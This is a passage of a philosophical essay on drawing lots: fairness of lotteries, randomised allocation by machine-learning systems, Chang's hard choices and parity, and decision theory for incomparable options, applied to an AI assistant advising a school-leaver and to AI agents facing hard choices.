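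Henning imagines several hungry people and a single can of food. If an organiser hands out can openers before allocating the can, everyone has reason to want an opener. It doesn't follow that an opener benefits those who don't get the can, or that this procedure is better than allocating the can and an opener together. A chance of receiving a good may likewise be useful only as a step towards receiving it.

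In a second example, you and another person need rescuing. The rescuer will either toss a fair coin to decide whom to save or, without any lottery, save the person whose name she wrote down earlier. You think the name is equally likely to be yours or the other person's. Henning thinks you would not pay anything to have the coin tossed, because your prospects are the same either way. If you were slightly more confident that the name was yours, you would have reason to prefer that she use the written name. But if a chance were a good in its own right, the coin might still be better for you, which seems absurd.

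Piller replies that Henning's examples count against Kornhauser and Sager's 1988 argument that a lottery divides an indivisible good into equal shares of probability, but not against Broome's. As Piller reads him, Broome argues that a hospital treats patients in two ways, through the procedure it uses and through the outcome. A draw treats them equally in the first way and unequally in the second, so it partly satisfies the requirement of fairness. It can do this without satisfying anyone's claim to a kidney, even in part.

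Broome's wording allows both readings, since he adds that a draw helps only if a chance counts as a surrogate satisfaction "of her claim". Piller's version avoids the can opener problem, but it raises the question of why equal chances are the sort of equal treatment that matters. Sending both patients equally polite letters would also treat them equally, but it would not make the allocation fairer. A chance seems more relevant than a letter because it could have led to a kidney. But that explanation again relies on the link between the chance and the good, which Henning questions.

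### What to tell the loser

After a coin toss, the rescuer can truthfully tell the person who loses, "you could easily have won". She can't truthfully say that if she wrote the winner's name on the paper long beforehand, even if neither person knew whose name it was.

Equal odds don't guarantee a good answer to the loser, even when the process was random. Dutch universities used to allocate some oversubscribed courses by lottery. Suppose two people who entered such a lottery as students are now fifty and competing for a scarce good, and an official gives it to whichever of them drew the lower number back then. Both have forgotten their numbers, so as far as they know the odds are equal. But the loser could have won only by drawing a different number at eighteen, which might have sent her to another city, with other friends and another career. "You could easily have won" would then be true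 mainly of a person she never became. A fresh coin toss gives her a better reason to accept the result, and spares her from learning that it was settled before she began to hope.

This is a good argument for preferring one lottery to another, but it supports holding a lottery at all only if the loser is entitled to that kind of reason. Henning's rescuer could still answer that she had to save someone.

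### Whether anyone can set the weights

In *Broome's Theory of Fairness and the Problem of Quantifying the Strengths of Claims*, Kirkpatrick and Eastwood (2014) object that it is almost impossible to calculate the right weights for a lottery. If one patient is about to lose an arm and another a finger, the arm matters more, but it is hard to say how many times more. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood add that Broome excludes the authorities and rules that might help, and conclude that fairness does not require satisfying claims in proportion to their strength.

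Piller answers that some weights are easy to set. If two people finish a shared task and one of them worked nine hours and the other worked one, the proportions are clear. For the arm and the finger, he would accept any chance between about 75% and 98% for the patient with the stronger claim. If the hospital had to hold a lottery, it could draw a number from that range and use it as the weight. He also denies that Broome rules out experts, since Broome only mentions that they may be biased.

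Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, apply Broome's theory to software that allocates jobs and benefits. They reply that every method of allocation has to measure something, so the difficulty of measurement isn't special to claims. That is true, but a weighted lottery needs more measurement than a ranking does. A hospital can give the kidney to the patient with the stronger claim if it knows only whose claim is stronger, but to hold a weighted lottery it also needs to know how much stronger that claim is.

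Incomparable claims are harder still to weigh. Following Derek Parfit, Vong allows that there may be no truth about how strong some claims are relative to others. Elster's tax lawyer and public defender might have claims of this kind. No single pair of weights would be correct, though a range of them might be defensible. If that range included equal chances, an even draw would be one of several defensible procedures.

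### A career has no claims

Broome's theory, like Stone's rule, gives the school-leaver no reason to draw lots among music, nursing and farming, because none of them has a claim on her.

Her parents complicate this a little, because gratitude can create claims. They may have a claim to her help when they retire, but she could satisfy it by finding a tenant for the farm. Even if they had a claim to her taking over the farm, no one would have a rival claim to her becoming a musician or a nurse. Hospital patients need nurses, but she does not owe them her career, just as a stranger does not owe Piller an onion. She might have to weigh her parents' claim against her own hopes, but tossing a coin would not make the decision any fairer to them.

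### The people behind the options

The colleges, employers, charities and authors that an assistant names do have something to gain. But when three nursing colleges suit the school-leaver equally well, do the two not listed first have a claim to that position?

The colleges' need for students is not enough to give them a claim, for the same reason that Piller's need for an onion is not, but their merit might be. Jain and colleagues note that the best candidate for a job has no claim on a company with no vacancies, but may have one once there is an opening. A company whose assistant offers to find suitable colleges has arguably created something like an opening. A college that suits the school-leaver just as well as those in the answer could then object to being left out, especially if the company had promised to list the most suitable colleges and the college had relied on that promise.

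A teacher who recommends only the college she attended doesn't seem to wrong other colleges, because she advises just a few pupils a year and they know she favours it. A public careers service, which spends taxes and claims to be neutral, probably does owe the colleges even treatment. An assistant run by a private company and used by a large share of all school-leavers is somewhere in between. Who holds the claim also depends on the kind of option. A living novelist loses sales when an assistant leaves her out, while a dead one loses nothing. A charity's claim would come mainly from the people it helps.

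Any such claims would have to be weighed against the school-leaver's interest in a good answer. If one college clearly suits her best, it belongs at the top, and fairness to the others is no reason to send her somewhere worse. If the colleges are equally good for her, or incomparable, an even draw for first place leaves her no worse off in any way she could identify.

First place is also easier to share fairly than a kidney. Only one college can come first in a single answer, but over a thousand answers the assistant can give each college a turn. If it draws a new order each time, each of three colleges will usually come first between about 300 and 365 times. Broome and Lazenby would have little to disagree about, because both the chances and the outcomes would be nearly equal. If the company instead drew one order when it built the assistant and always used it, the colleges would have had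 equal chances beforehand, but one of them would come first in all thousand answers.

### Randomised allocation by machine learning

The difference between one decision and many also matters in hiring. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but perhaps wrongs nobody by being arbitrary, since the others can apply elsewhere. If most employers use the same screening software, and it relies on something equally irrelevant, the same applicants are rejected by most employers. A program can learn such a rule by accident, for instance because the few graduates of one college in its training records happened to be poor employees. Programs from different suppliers may learn the same rule if they are trained on the same records. Being shut out of a whole field is a serious harm, and an arbitrary rule does not justify it.

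Jain and colleagues combine this worry with Broome's theory. They report that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the same supplier of hiring software, HireVue. Their proposal is to replace strict selection by score with a weighted draw. If person *i* has a claim of strength *c<sub>i</sub>*, the chance of winning the next place is

*c<sub>i</sub>* / (the sum of the claims of everyone still in the draw).

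The software repeats this until it has filled every place. People with stronger claims get better chances, and everyone with a claim has some chance. Selecting the highest scores would leave some people with claims no chance at all, while an even lottery would ignore how strong each claim is.

If a hospital applied this rule to Elster's patients one kidney at a time, with a claim of four for each young patient and one for each old patient, old patients would get about 2.7 of the ten kidneys on average instead of two, because young patients who win early leave the draw. To give each old patient a chance of exactly one in five and each young patient four in five, the hospital would need a different procedure, such as Elster's stratified draw.

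Jain and colleagues measure the harm of repeated rejection by the share of people whom every decision-maker turns down. Suppose four employers each interview 25 of the same 100 applicants. If all four use the same ranking, 75 applicants get no interview, but if each holds a separate draw with equal chances, the expected number is 100 × 0.75<sup>4</sup>, or about 32. This comparison makes the lottery look better than it is, because it ignores any difference in merit.

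A full lottery can admit many weaker candidates, so Jain and colleagues also tested a partial one. It gives half the places to the people with the highest scores and fills the rest by a weighted lottery among those nearest the cut-off. In a simulation in which a quarter of people were selected and most had claims near the average, the partial lottery lowered expected usefulness to the decision-maker by 2%. With more than two decision-makers, it could reduce the share of people rejected by all of them by over 20%.

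They then used Swiss unemployment records from 2003, treating people as having a claim to help if they would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. Three kinds of model predicted who those people were. Among the quarter with the highest predictions, only 63.3% stayed unemployed that long. A partial lottery near the cut-off reduced this figure by just 0.8 percentage points. The loss was small because the models were wrong about more than a third of the people they ranked highest, and a slightly higher score near the cut-off was weak evidence of a stronger claim.

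Another version uses chance only where models disagree. Jain and colleagues trained each kind of model eleven times on different halves of the data. People whom all eleven models placed in the top quarter got help without a draw, and the others entered a draw weighted by how many models had selected them. For one kind of model, the draw filled 32% of the places, but the share of recipients who would have stayed unemployed fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%. Drawing lots for the same number of places near the cut-off lowered the share to 63.7%.

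Jain and colleagues would not randomise every decision. They exclude criminal verdicts, because a court has to decide whether each defendant is guilty, and defendants are not competing for a limited number of acquittals. They also reject the natural inconsistency of human judges as a substitute for a lottery, because human errors tend to fall on people who are already disadvantaged.

*Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) supports drawing lots near the cut-off. It examines the common alternative of searching among many equally accurate models for one that produces a fairer allocation. In its case study, randomising near the cut-off did better than every such method on each measure of fairness, and reduced usefulness by around 1%.

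*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) challenges the worry about exclusion itself. If the number of jobs is fixed and each person takes one, the same number of people end up without work whether or not employers share a program. A shared program is also not always more likely to shut out a whole social group, because that depends on the model of hiring one assumes. The paper suggests that critics might do better to object that fewer people have any *chance* of a job when all employers use the same program. This objection works only if chances matter in themselves, so anyone persuaded by Henning's can openers will probably not accept it.

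Interviews and positions in an assistant's answers are different, because the same applicant or college can receive them repeatedly. If an assistant always puts the same one of three equally suitable colleges first, the other two never come first. They can complain about that outcome whether or not a chance of coming first has any value in itself.

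## The argument that a hard choice should be made and not drawn

Fairness gives the school-leaver no reason for or against tossing a coin between music, nursing and the farm. But Ruth Chang writes in *Hard Choices* that it would be "intrinsically irrational" to choose between two careers by flipping a coin, even when neither is better. A coin can only select a career, whereas Chang thinks a person can commit to one and so give herself a reason for it that she did not have before.

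### Why Chang thinks careers are on a par

The argument has five steps.

1. In a hard choice, the reasons that the world supplies do not settle which option to take.
2. If the options were equally good, it would be rational to toss a coin.
3. If it were merely indeterminate which option was better, it would be rational to settle the matter arbitrarily.
4. Settling a choice between careers arbitrarily seems to miss something.
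5. So the careers are neither equally good nor indeterminate in rank. If they can be compared at all, they are on a par.

The fourth step rests on intuition, and the "if" in the fifth needs its own argument. In the first of Chang's two arguments for it, someone who picks between two identical cans of soup has concluded that they are equally good. If two options could not be compared at all, there would be no conclusion to reach, and a person could only "plump" for one, which Chang does not count as using reason. But people do use reason to choose careers, so Chang infers that careers must be comparable. *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?* (Chang, 2012) defends the premise behind this argument, that only a comparison between the options can justify choosing one of them.

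The second argument works by small steps. Boot (2008) sets it out with numbers in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*. Career A scores 10 for salary and 5 for working environment, while career B scores 5 for salary and 10 for environment. If A's salary score falls to 1, A is clearly worse than B, so the two are comparable. A's salary score is then raised back to 10, one point at a time. Chang holds that a small change in a single respect cannot make comparable careers incomparable, so the original A must also be comparable with B.

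Boot objects that one of those small steps changes the problem. Until A's salary score passes 5, A is no better than B in any respect, so nobody has to weigh salary against environment. Above 5 they do, and the two sides disagree about whether anyone can. Chang later limited the argument to careers that already involve such a trade-off. Boot replies that one career then looks clearly worse only because its advantage in salary is too small to matter, so we still learn nothing about careers with large advantages on both sides. This objection seems good, and it leaves the case for parity depending heavily on the first argument.

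Chang thinks two options are on a par if they are in the same neighbourhood of value overall but good in very different ways. For example, a teacher might give a B both to an original but poorly developed essay and to a well-written one that only repeats what was covered in class. Chang allows that the difference in value between two options can have a size without favouring either one.

### Committing and drifting

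Chang distinguishes two sources of reasons. "Given" reasons come from facts outside the chooser's will, such as the pay in nursing or the pleasure of playing in an orchestra. "Will-based" reasons exist because the chooser has committed to something. Suppose the school-leaver's given reasons leave her three paths on a par, and she commits to the close contact with patients that nursing would bring. That contact was already a given reason to choose nursing, and her commitment makes it a will-based reason too. She may then have most reason overall to become a nurse. Another school-leaver with the same options could commit to music and have most reason to pursue it.

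A commitment of this kind differs from a promise, because nobody else has to accept it and the person who makes it can undo it a moment later. Chang argues that people can create reasons this way only when their given reasons are on a par, since otherwise they could will themselves a reason to commit murder. So if the farm's debts would ruin the school-leaver, she cannot make farming the right choice by committing to it.

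Chang's wider motive is freedom. If all reasons came from outside, a rational person could only discover and obey them, and Kant thought this would make people slaves to their reasons. Chang argues that people partly shape who they are through their commitments in hard choices.

A person facing a hard choice may also drift, which means taking an option intentionally but without standing behind any feature of it, perhaps because it is the easiest path or would please her parents. Chang writes that "law schools are populated with drifters," but she accepts that drifting is rational, because a drifter does not act against her given reasons.

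This makes it hard to see why a coin toss would be irrational, since neither the drifter nor the person who tosses a coin stands behind an option. One of Chang's own examples of drifting is a person who gets whatever haircut the salon is offering that day, which is close to drawing lots. Her account better supports the weaker claim that someone who tosses a coin passes up a chance to commit. Costella (2024), in *Hard Choices and Ultimate Ends*, also does not rule out arbitrary choice. She argues that plumping in a hard choice is impermissible but picking is legitimate.

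### Whether vagueness could explain the hardness

John Broome holds instead that "better" is vague. Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, objects that people can settle vague questions by decree. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can decide to call him bald, and no question remains. But if the school-leaver decrees that music is better than nursing, the question of how the two compare stays open. Chang calls this remaining question a "resolutional remainder" and thinks that vagueness cannot explain it.

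Defenders of vagueness have answered that careers only seem different because so much depends on them, or because we know that other sensible people would decree the opposite. Chang replies with a case where little is at stake. A primary school teacher compares two very different finger paintings and arbitrarily declares Timmy's more beautiful than Tommy's. This leaves open how the paintings compare, even if nobody cares about the answer and the teacher feels no unease. The defenders could say instead that decrees never settle questions of value, but Chang thinks vagueness would then not help explain why the cases are hard.

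The objection is strong against anyone who declares music better, but tossing a coin doesn't require declaring anything. A school-leaver who chooses nursing college by tossing a coin can agree that how nursing compares with music is still as open a question as before. The remainder therefore shows that a draw cannot determine which career is better, but leaves open whether she may use one to decide what to do. An assistant that lists careers in random order, and tells her so, also makes no claim about which is better, but it would make the kind of decree that Chang criticises if it drew "nursing" and then wrote as though nursing were better.

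### Raz and Boot on reason and the will

Joseph Raz thinks that options like these cannot be compared at all, but that people can still choose rationally between them. As Boot explains Raz's view, reason rules out the bad options and leaves the others eligible, and the chooser's will then determines which of them to take. In Raz's example of a choice between a pear and a banana, wanting the pear is not a reason to have it, but if the fruits are incomparable, wanting the pear is enough to make taking it rational.

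*Hard Choices* raises a dilemma for Raz. If the want was relevant from the start, it should already have counted in the comparison, and the pear was probably better all along. If the want was not relevant, bringing it in later changes the question. The commitments in Chang's own account also come in after the comparison, so she has to show that they escape the same dilemma. She answers that a commitment creates a new reason, whereas the want Raz appeals to already existed.

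Boot doubts that this is much of a difference. Chang had described will-based reasons to him in correspondence, and he found nothing in the description that Raz could not say about the will. He also argues that someone choosing between two careers is in the same position whether the careers are on a par or cannot be compared at all. In both cases she may take either, it still matters which she takes, and she has no reason that outweighs the reasons on the other side. Boot likens the label "on a par" to a new explanation of an untreatable disease, which does not make the disease curable.

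Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, argues that parity does make a practical difference. Suppose the school-leaver turns down nursing with a £500 grant to study music, and then gives up music for nursing without the grant. Neither step takes her to a worse option, but she ends up with less than she could have had. This cannot happen with equally good options. Chang concludes that when options are on a par, whether someone may choose one of them depends on what she has already turned down. Boot replies that people need the same restriction if the options cannot be compared at all. He seems right that whether the options are called "on a par" or "incomparable" matters little to someone wondering whether to toss a coin. The more important question for her is whether a person can create a reason by committing to an option. Raz's account, in which the will simply settles the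 choice, doesn't obviously rule out settling it with a coin.

Boot thinks that when a person chooses arbitrarily about her own life, the choice may at least help to form her identity. A government choosing between economic growth and the environment usually has no single will to express, so Boot thinks its arbitrary choices cannot have this benefit. This makes the argument for commitment weaker in the public cases where Elster recommends lotteries.

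### Which hard choices call for thought

If either option is permissible, it is not obvious why anyone should keep thinking about the choice. *The Hardness of the Practical Might* (Tenenbaum 2024) describes Mary, an academic who has advised many colleagues on early retirement. After going through each colleague's finances and plans, she has always concluded that retiring and continuing to work were on a par. When she has to decide for herself, she is practically certain that her options are on a par too. Tenenbaum still thinks it would be bizarre for her to take one without any thought.

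His explanation is that people should choose an option for reasons that really support it. Suppose a menu offers asparagus soup that is both tasty and healthy, raw broccoli that is healthier but not tasty, and a cheese soufflé that is tastier but not healthy. It makes sense to order the soup because it is both tasty and healthy, but not just because it is tasty, since the soufflé is tastier. Likewise, Mary may do well to retire early to write novels. But she has chosen badly if she retires early to live near her family in Minnesota when her university would have let her work from there on full pay. If she knows that both options are permissible, she knows only that each can be chosen for good reasons, and she still has to check that her own reasons are good ones.

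Suppose the school-leaver tosses a coin and the result is nursing. She would still have to work out her reason for becoming a nurse. If it is to live near her parents, the farm would do that better, and the toss would not reveal her mistake. But she could first find a sound reason for each path and only then toss the coin. She would become a nurse for the sake of the patients, and the toss would explain only why she did not act on her equally sound reason for music. Tenenbaum himself accepts that deliberation has to stop somewhere. His argument is a good one against tossing a coin too early, but it doesn't show that she may never toss one.

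Tenenbaum also doubts that commitment explains why such choices need thought. If the school-leaver's given reasons are on a par, they cannot settle which sort of person she should become, and the reasons she might create do not exist yet, so it is unclear what she would be thinking about. In practice, people in her position seem to keep weighing the same merits of the same careers.

Philosophers' belief that random choice is inappropriate in hard cases rests mainly on their own intuitions. Reuter and Messerli (2017), in *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, tested this belief in experiments, and their results count against it. They also question whether experts' intuitions are representative. This does not refute Chang, because most people could be wrong about what is rational. But the fourth step of her argument relies on how a coin toss *seems*, and that step is weaker if a coin toss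 seems that way mostly to philosophers.

### Sartre's student and a holiday

Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in wartime who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying at home with his mother. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, compares this with choosing a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, or Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings. Both choices can be hard in the same sense, because a small improvement to one option may not settle either choice. Wang thinks a coin toss often seems unfitting for the student but is entirely appropriate for the holiday.

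If that is right, incomparability cannot be what makes a coin toss seem wrong, since both pairs of options are incomparable. One of Tenenbaum's examples suggests that the student's higher stakes aren't enough to explain it either. A doctor has a drug that will save one of two patients and do nothing for the other, but she cannot find out which patient it will save because hackers have attacked the hospital's computers. She should simply pick one and hope, even though a life is at stake.

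The doctor has nothing further to think about. Neither does the person in another of Tenenbaum's cases, who has time to rescue either a beloved family portrait or a son's graduation yearbook from a fire. These are incomparable, and both matter a great deal to the owner, but the reasons for saving each are already clear, and Tenenbaum sees no need for deliberation. By contrast, the student's choice will shape most of what he does afterwards, and he can still ask himself what he hopes to achieve by fighting, or what his mother would need from him. A coin toss probably seems wrong when a choice will shape so much of someone's life and they still have more to think about. Both conditions also hold for the school-leaver, at least at first, but hardly for someone choosing a weekend in Lisbon.

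According to Wang, Chang would find something wrong with tossing a coin even to choose the holiday. The disagreement may have little practical effect, because Chang allows that low stakes or a lack of time can be good outside grounds for settling a hard case, so her view need not require long deliberation over a trip.

### A machine that has to decide

Chang's essay *Human in the Loop!* (2024) applies her view to AI. It proposes, as Wang quotes it, that in hard choices a machine "should halt its processing and await human input". She reasons that if machines are to share our values and also choose for us, they should face hard choices as we do.

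Wang, who revised the paper in 2026, doubts that this works in general. People have long let ordinary computer programs make decisions for them without asking whether the programs could recognise a hard choice. Speed is a more practical problem. A self-driving car may meet many hard choices on one journey, and handing each of them to the driver would defeat the car's purpose and could cause accidents. Wang thinks the same is probably true of automated trading and of some medical and military systems.

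However, people can sometimes give their input in advance. Wang describes a study in which researchers simulated hundreds of rules for distributing donated livers in the United States. Wider sharing gives the sickest patients a better chance wherever they live, but the organs spend longer in transit. The researchers discarded every rule that another rule beat on every measure, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. Once policymakers adopt a rule, software can rank the patients for each liver without further human input. This answers the objection from speed where people can foresee the trade-off and are willing to settle it openly. The trade-offs in self-driving cars are often not settled this way. Engineers set the weights for safety, comfort and progress by testing, and Wang notes that nobody claims these weights express a defensible ethical judgement.

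Wang compares three things an AI agent could do after recognising a hard choice. It could hand the choice back to a person, as Chang proposes. It could pick at random, which is fast, uses few resources and is perhaps fairer, though Wang agrees that this is not always appropriate. Or it could revise its own aims until it preferred one option, much as the student might remake himself by deciding to fight.

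Wang argues that no known technology lets an AI agent do the last of these the way people do. Some systems adjust their own reward models, but only within frameworks that people have designed for their own purposes. Doing so more freely would also be risky, because an agent that could change its aims might adopt aims that conflict with ours, and people would find its decisions harder to interpret. There may also be some trade-offs that only people should make.

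The main argument for letting an agent revise its aims is that a random draw partly releases the agent from responsibility for the result, because it breaks the causal link between the agent's internal states and what it does. Wang concludes that if AI agents ought to be accountable for hard choices, they would have to resolve those choices themselves. Wang calls this "a big 'if'", because most philosophers seem to doubt that AI agents can be accountable at all.

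Stone values the broken link that worries Wang, because it stops bad reasons from affecting the outcome. A draw also need not free everyone from responsibility. If a hospital's software draws lots between two patients, the hospital is still answerable for using a draw and for deciding who was in the pool. As long as people rather than machines bear the responsibility, a draw seems to move it to these earlier decisions.

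### An adviser that offers a draw

When the school-leaver asks an assistant for advice, she is already the human in the loop, and speed is not a problem because she can take a week to think. Under Chang's proposal, the assistant would tell her that it cannot rank her three paths, set out the reasons for each and leave the decision to her, though it would still have to mention one path first.

But choosing the order of the list is different from choosing a career. The order matters for how well the answer informs her, and putting music first may inform her exactly as well as putting nursing first. The small improvement test supports this, because if one order made the answer slightly clearer, that would be enough reason to use it. Chang accepts coin tosses between equally good options, so her argument against drawing lots for a career does not rule out drawing lots for the order in which an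 assistant lists careers.

Her argument also does not justify the assistant committing on the school-leaver's behalf, because a commitment gets its force from the will of the person who makes it. If a company trained its assistant to choose music, it would replace thousands of people's preferences with its own, and none of those people would have committed to anything.

A random *recommendation* is harder to defend. Tenenbaum imagines Jeri, who lets a planner decide where to go, whom to marry and which career to take up. The planner explains very little but reasons much better than Jeri. Tenenbaum still thinks something is seriously wrong with living like this. A school-leaver who followed a hidden draw would be worse off than Jeri, because there would be no reasoning behind the advice. She would also probably believe that the reasons favoured nursing, so she would not realise that she had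 anything to commit to.

Suppose instead that the assistant tells her that it drew "nursing" by lot and that she is free to ignore the result. In principle, she can still accept the result and commit to something about nursing, such as the contact with patients. Chang does not specify how an option must come to a person's attention, and a commitment that starts with a draw seems no less the person's own than one that starts with a teacher's chance remark.

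A right to refuse the result of a draw does little for someone who is inclined to drift, because accepting the result is easier than refusing it. If 900 school-leavers would each drift into whichever of the three careers an assistant named first, an assistant that always began with music would send all 900 into music, while a random order would send about 300 into each career. The draw would spread them across the careers, but they would all still be drifting. An assistant might do more by first asking them what they would want from each career, since their answers would give them grounds for refusing the result.

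## What decision theory says about a draw between incomparable options

Even if a coin toss commits the school-leaver to nothing, it might be a good or a bad bet. Decision theorists usually judge bets by giving each outcome a number and averaging them, but a single number for each career would rank music against nursing, which are supposed to be incomparable. Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, describes a method that instead uses a set of value functions. One option is better than another if every function gives it a higher value. Two options are equally good if every function gives them the same value, and incomparable if each gets a higher value than the other from some of the functions.

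Two functions are enough for the school-leaver. The first might put most weight on creative work and the second on security.

| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 10 | 6 |
| Nursing | 6 | 10 |
| Nursing with the £500 grant | 7 | 11 |
| Even draw between music and nursing | 8 | 8 |

Music is incomparable with nursing, and the grant doesn't change that, because music still scores higher on the first function. Nursing with the grant scores higher on both functions than nursing without it, so the model reproduces the small improvement test.

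The value of a draw is the average of the values of its outcomes, weighted by their chances. An even draw between music and nursing therefore scores ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8 on the first function and ½ × 6 + ½ × 10 = 8 on the second. The draw scores lower than music on the first function and higher on the second, so the two are incomparable, and the draw is incomparable with nursing for the same reason. Judged by outcomes alone, she may either toss a coin or choose a career without one.

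The model also gives no reason to prefer even odds. If the chance of music is *p*, the draw scores 6 + 4*p* on the first function and 10 − 4*p* on the second. Increasing *p* raises the first score and lowers the second, so any two draws with different odds are incomparable. Anyone who wants exactly even odds needs another reason, such as fairness between people with claims.

### Adding the farm

Suppose the farm scores 9 on both functions. Music scores 10 on the first and nursing scores 10 on the second, but neither scores higher than the farm on both, so all three paths are incomparable. An even draw over all three scores (10 + 6 + 9) ÷ 3, or about 8.3, on both functions, and an even draw between music and nursing scores 8. The farm is better than either draw, so on this theory she would make a mistake by drawing lots.

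On each function, the farm is one point below the better of the other two careers and three points above the worse. If she gives up the farm for a coin toss between music and nursing, she is as likely to lose three points as to gain one, whichever function she uses. The farm is a good compromise between the two, and it beats every draw between them that gives music a chance of more than 25% and less than 75%.

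If both functions gave the farm 7 instead, it would still be incomparable with music and with nursing, but an even draw between those two would be better than the farm. The small improvement test doesn't distinguish a farm that scores 9 from one that scores 7, because it only compares careers with each other. An assistant could find out more by asking whether she would rather have the farm for certain or toss a coin between music and nursing. If she prefers the farm, the assistant should not draw lots, and if she prefers the coin toss, it should leave the farm out of the draw.

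She may have no answer to that question either. If she also had a third function that gave music 10, nursing 6 and the farm 7, it would give the even draw 8, and the farm and the draw would be incomparable. So the theory rules out a draw only if the farm scores higher than the draw on all her ways of weighing the careers.

This matters for an assistant that only randomises the order of its list. If a school-leaver will drift into whichever career comes first, a random order amounts to a draw over all three. With the original scores, that draw would be worth about 8.3 to her, while a list that always began with the farm would be worth 9. An assistant will seldom know anyone's scores this well, and scores differ between school-leavers, but a random order isn't automatically the safe choice for people who don't read past the first item.

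### Negative dominance

Many people will find it hard to believe that the farm can be better than a draw when it is not better than anything the draw could produce. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) turned this reaction into a principle called negative dominance. Under this principle, one lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. A guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery with one possible outcome. The farm is not better than music, nursing or itself, so negative dominance implies that it is not better than either draw.

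Where all outcomes can be ranked, every plausible decision theory already satisfies this principle. Lederman (2023) also points out in *Of marbles and matchsticks* that a person who enters a lottery receives only one of its prizes, never the lottery itself. He adds that if a person may take any of several options when all are available, it would be strange to forbid a gamble among them. By this reasoning, the school-leaver who may choose music, nursing or the farm may also roll a die to decide.

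One could try to save negative dominance by refusing to average the scores of incomparable careers. Lederman's example of Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks, shows that this is harder than it looks. Within the relevant range, she values each extra marble as much as the last, and likewise each extra matchstick. She neither likes nor dislikes risk. For her, trading two marbles for four matchsticks is incomparable with keeping what she has, and so is trading two matchsticks for four marbles. Should she let a coin decide which trade to make, or keep what she has?

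1. A coin toss to win or lose four matchsticks is exactly as good for her as no bet, and so is a coin toss to win or lose four marbles.
2. A four-sided die that selects one of those four results is therefore as good as no bet.
3. Now suppose that whenever she loses four of one thing, she receives four of the other. This improved die is better than no bet.
4. Two of its results give her four marbles, and cost her either four matchsticks or none. Together they are as good as giving up two matchsticks for four marbles. The other two results are likewise as good as giving up two marbles for four matchsticks.
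5. So the improved die is as good as a coin toss between the two trades, and that coin toss is better than no bet.

The second and fifth steps rely on a standard axiom called Independence, according to which one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when it remains so after both are mixed with a third lottery in the same proportion. No step averages marbles against matchsticks, yet Mira ends up with a reason to toss the coin even though neither trade is better than what she has. Her case is like that of the school-leaver whose farm scores 7.

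Lederman considers giving up Independence to keep negative dominance. This gives a consistent theory in which averages apply when every possible prize can be ranked against every other. An even draw between music and nursing would then not have a score of 8, so the farm would not beat it on score, and the school-leaver could draw lots among all three. But Independence has to fail even for people who are neutral about risk, and Lederman has no explanation of why it should.

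Keeping Independence also has a drawback, since it makes Mira favour a gamble for a feature that none of its prizes has. Lederman thinks this is easier to accept if, as Broome holds, "better" is vague. It might then be definite that the coin toss is better than no bet, but not definite that either trade is better than no bet. Lederman remains undecided, and doesn't regard the puzzle as strong evidence that all options can be ranked. Betterness between lives may be a different relation from betterness between gambles, and the puzzle need only raise problems for the second.

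### One coin for two people

In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use negative dominance to argue against incomparability itself. Their example is about careers as an artist and a banker, but it works just as well if the school-leaver has a friend with the same options. In that version, one fair coin decides both careers, in one of two ways.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
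| **Split draw** | | |
| School-leaver | Nursing | Music |
| Friend | Music | Nursing |
| **Shared draw** | | |
| School-leaver | Nursing with the grant | Music |
| Friend | Nursing with the grant | Music |

The split draw always produces one nurse and one musician. The shared draw produces two nurses with grants or two musicians. If the careers are incomparable, one of each seems incomparable with two of either kind, and a small grant shouldn't change that. So no outcome of the shared draw is better than any outcome of the split draw, and negative dominance implies that the shared draw is not better.

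But the shared draw gives each of the two people better prospects. Both draws give each person an even chance of nursing or music, and only the shared draw adds a grant to nursing. Tarsney and colleagues use a principle they call Personal Good, which says roughly that a lottery is better overall if it gives some people clearly better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. By this principle the shared draw is better, which contradicts the earlier conclusion that it is not.

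They prove that negative dominance and Personal Good together rule out incomparable lives, given some modest assumptions. One is that if two lives are incomparable for a person, outcomes that differ only in which of those lives the person leads are also incomparable. Another is that incomparability can persist after small improvements. They extend the proof to incomparability between whole populations, including views on which adding a person to the world makes it neither better nor worse nor equally good.

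A reader can avoid the contradiction by accepting that all lives are comparable, in which case one of the school-leaver's paths is at least as good as the others. Tarsney and colleagues present their result as an argument for this view, but they acknowledge that it seems backwards to use principles about lotteries to decide how an artist's life compares with a banker's. They also show that the two principles conflict in some cases with infinitely many possible outcomes, even if all the outcomes are comparable, so one of the principles must fail in some cases.

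Another response is to reject Personal Good. Egalitarians may do so because it ignores how equal people's lives turn out to be. It is also unclear whether a lottery can be good *for* someone, since people don't benefit from how their lives might have gone. Henning used the can opener example to raise the same doubt about Broome's view. Tarsney and colleagues reply that these worries are not specific to incomparability.

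They think someone who believes in incomparability would more naturally reject negative dominance, and they offer a weaker principle in its place. One lottery is better than another only if, on every admissible way of filling in the missing rankings, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second, though the pair of outcomes can differ each time. The farm that scores 9 meets this condition because it is better than nursing on the first function and better than music on the second.

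The weaker principle seems to keep the appeal of negative dominance. The school-leaver would be right to distrust advice to prefer the farm if no way of weighing her values put it above anything in the draw. But both of her ways of weighing them put the farm well above one of the two other careers, and they disagree only about which one.

### A bonus on a blind draw

A related puzzle is about choosing between two draws. In Schoenfield's example, you have money to give either to a programme that would serve fifty more free meals a day to homeless people or to a new arts programme in a poor school. You know that the two gifts are incomparable. You have to deliver the cash by car, and you remember that one office is to the east and the other to the west, but not which is which. You are about to pick a direction at random when you see a man carrying a heavy suitcase east. You could give him a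 lift if you drove that way, and the puzzle is whether you must.

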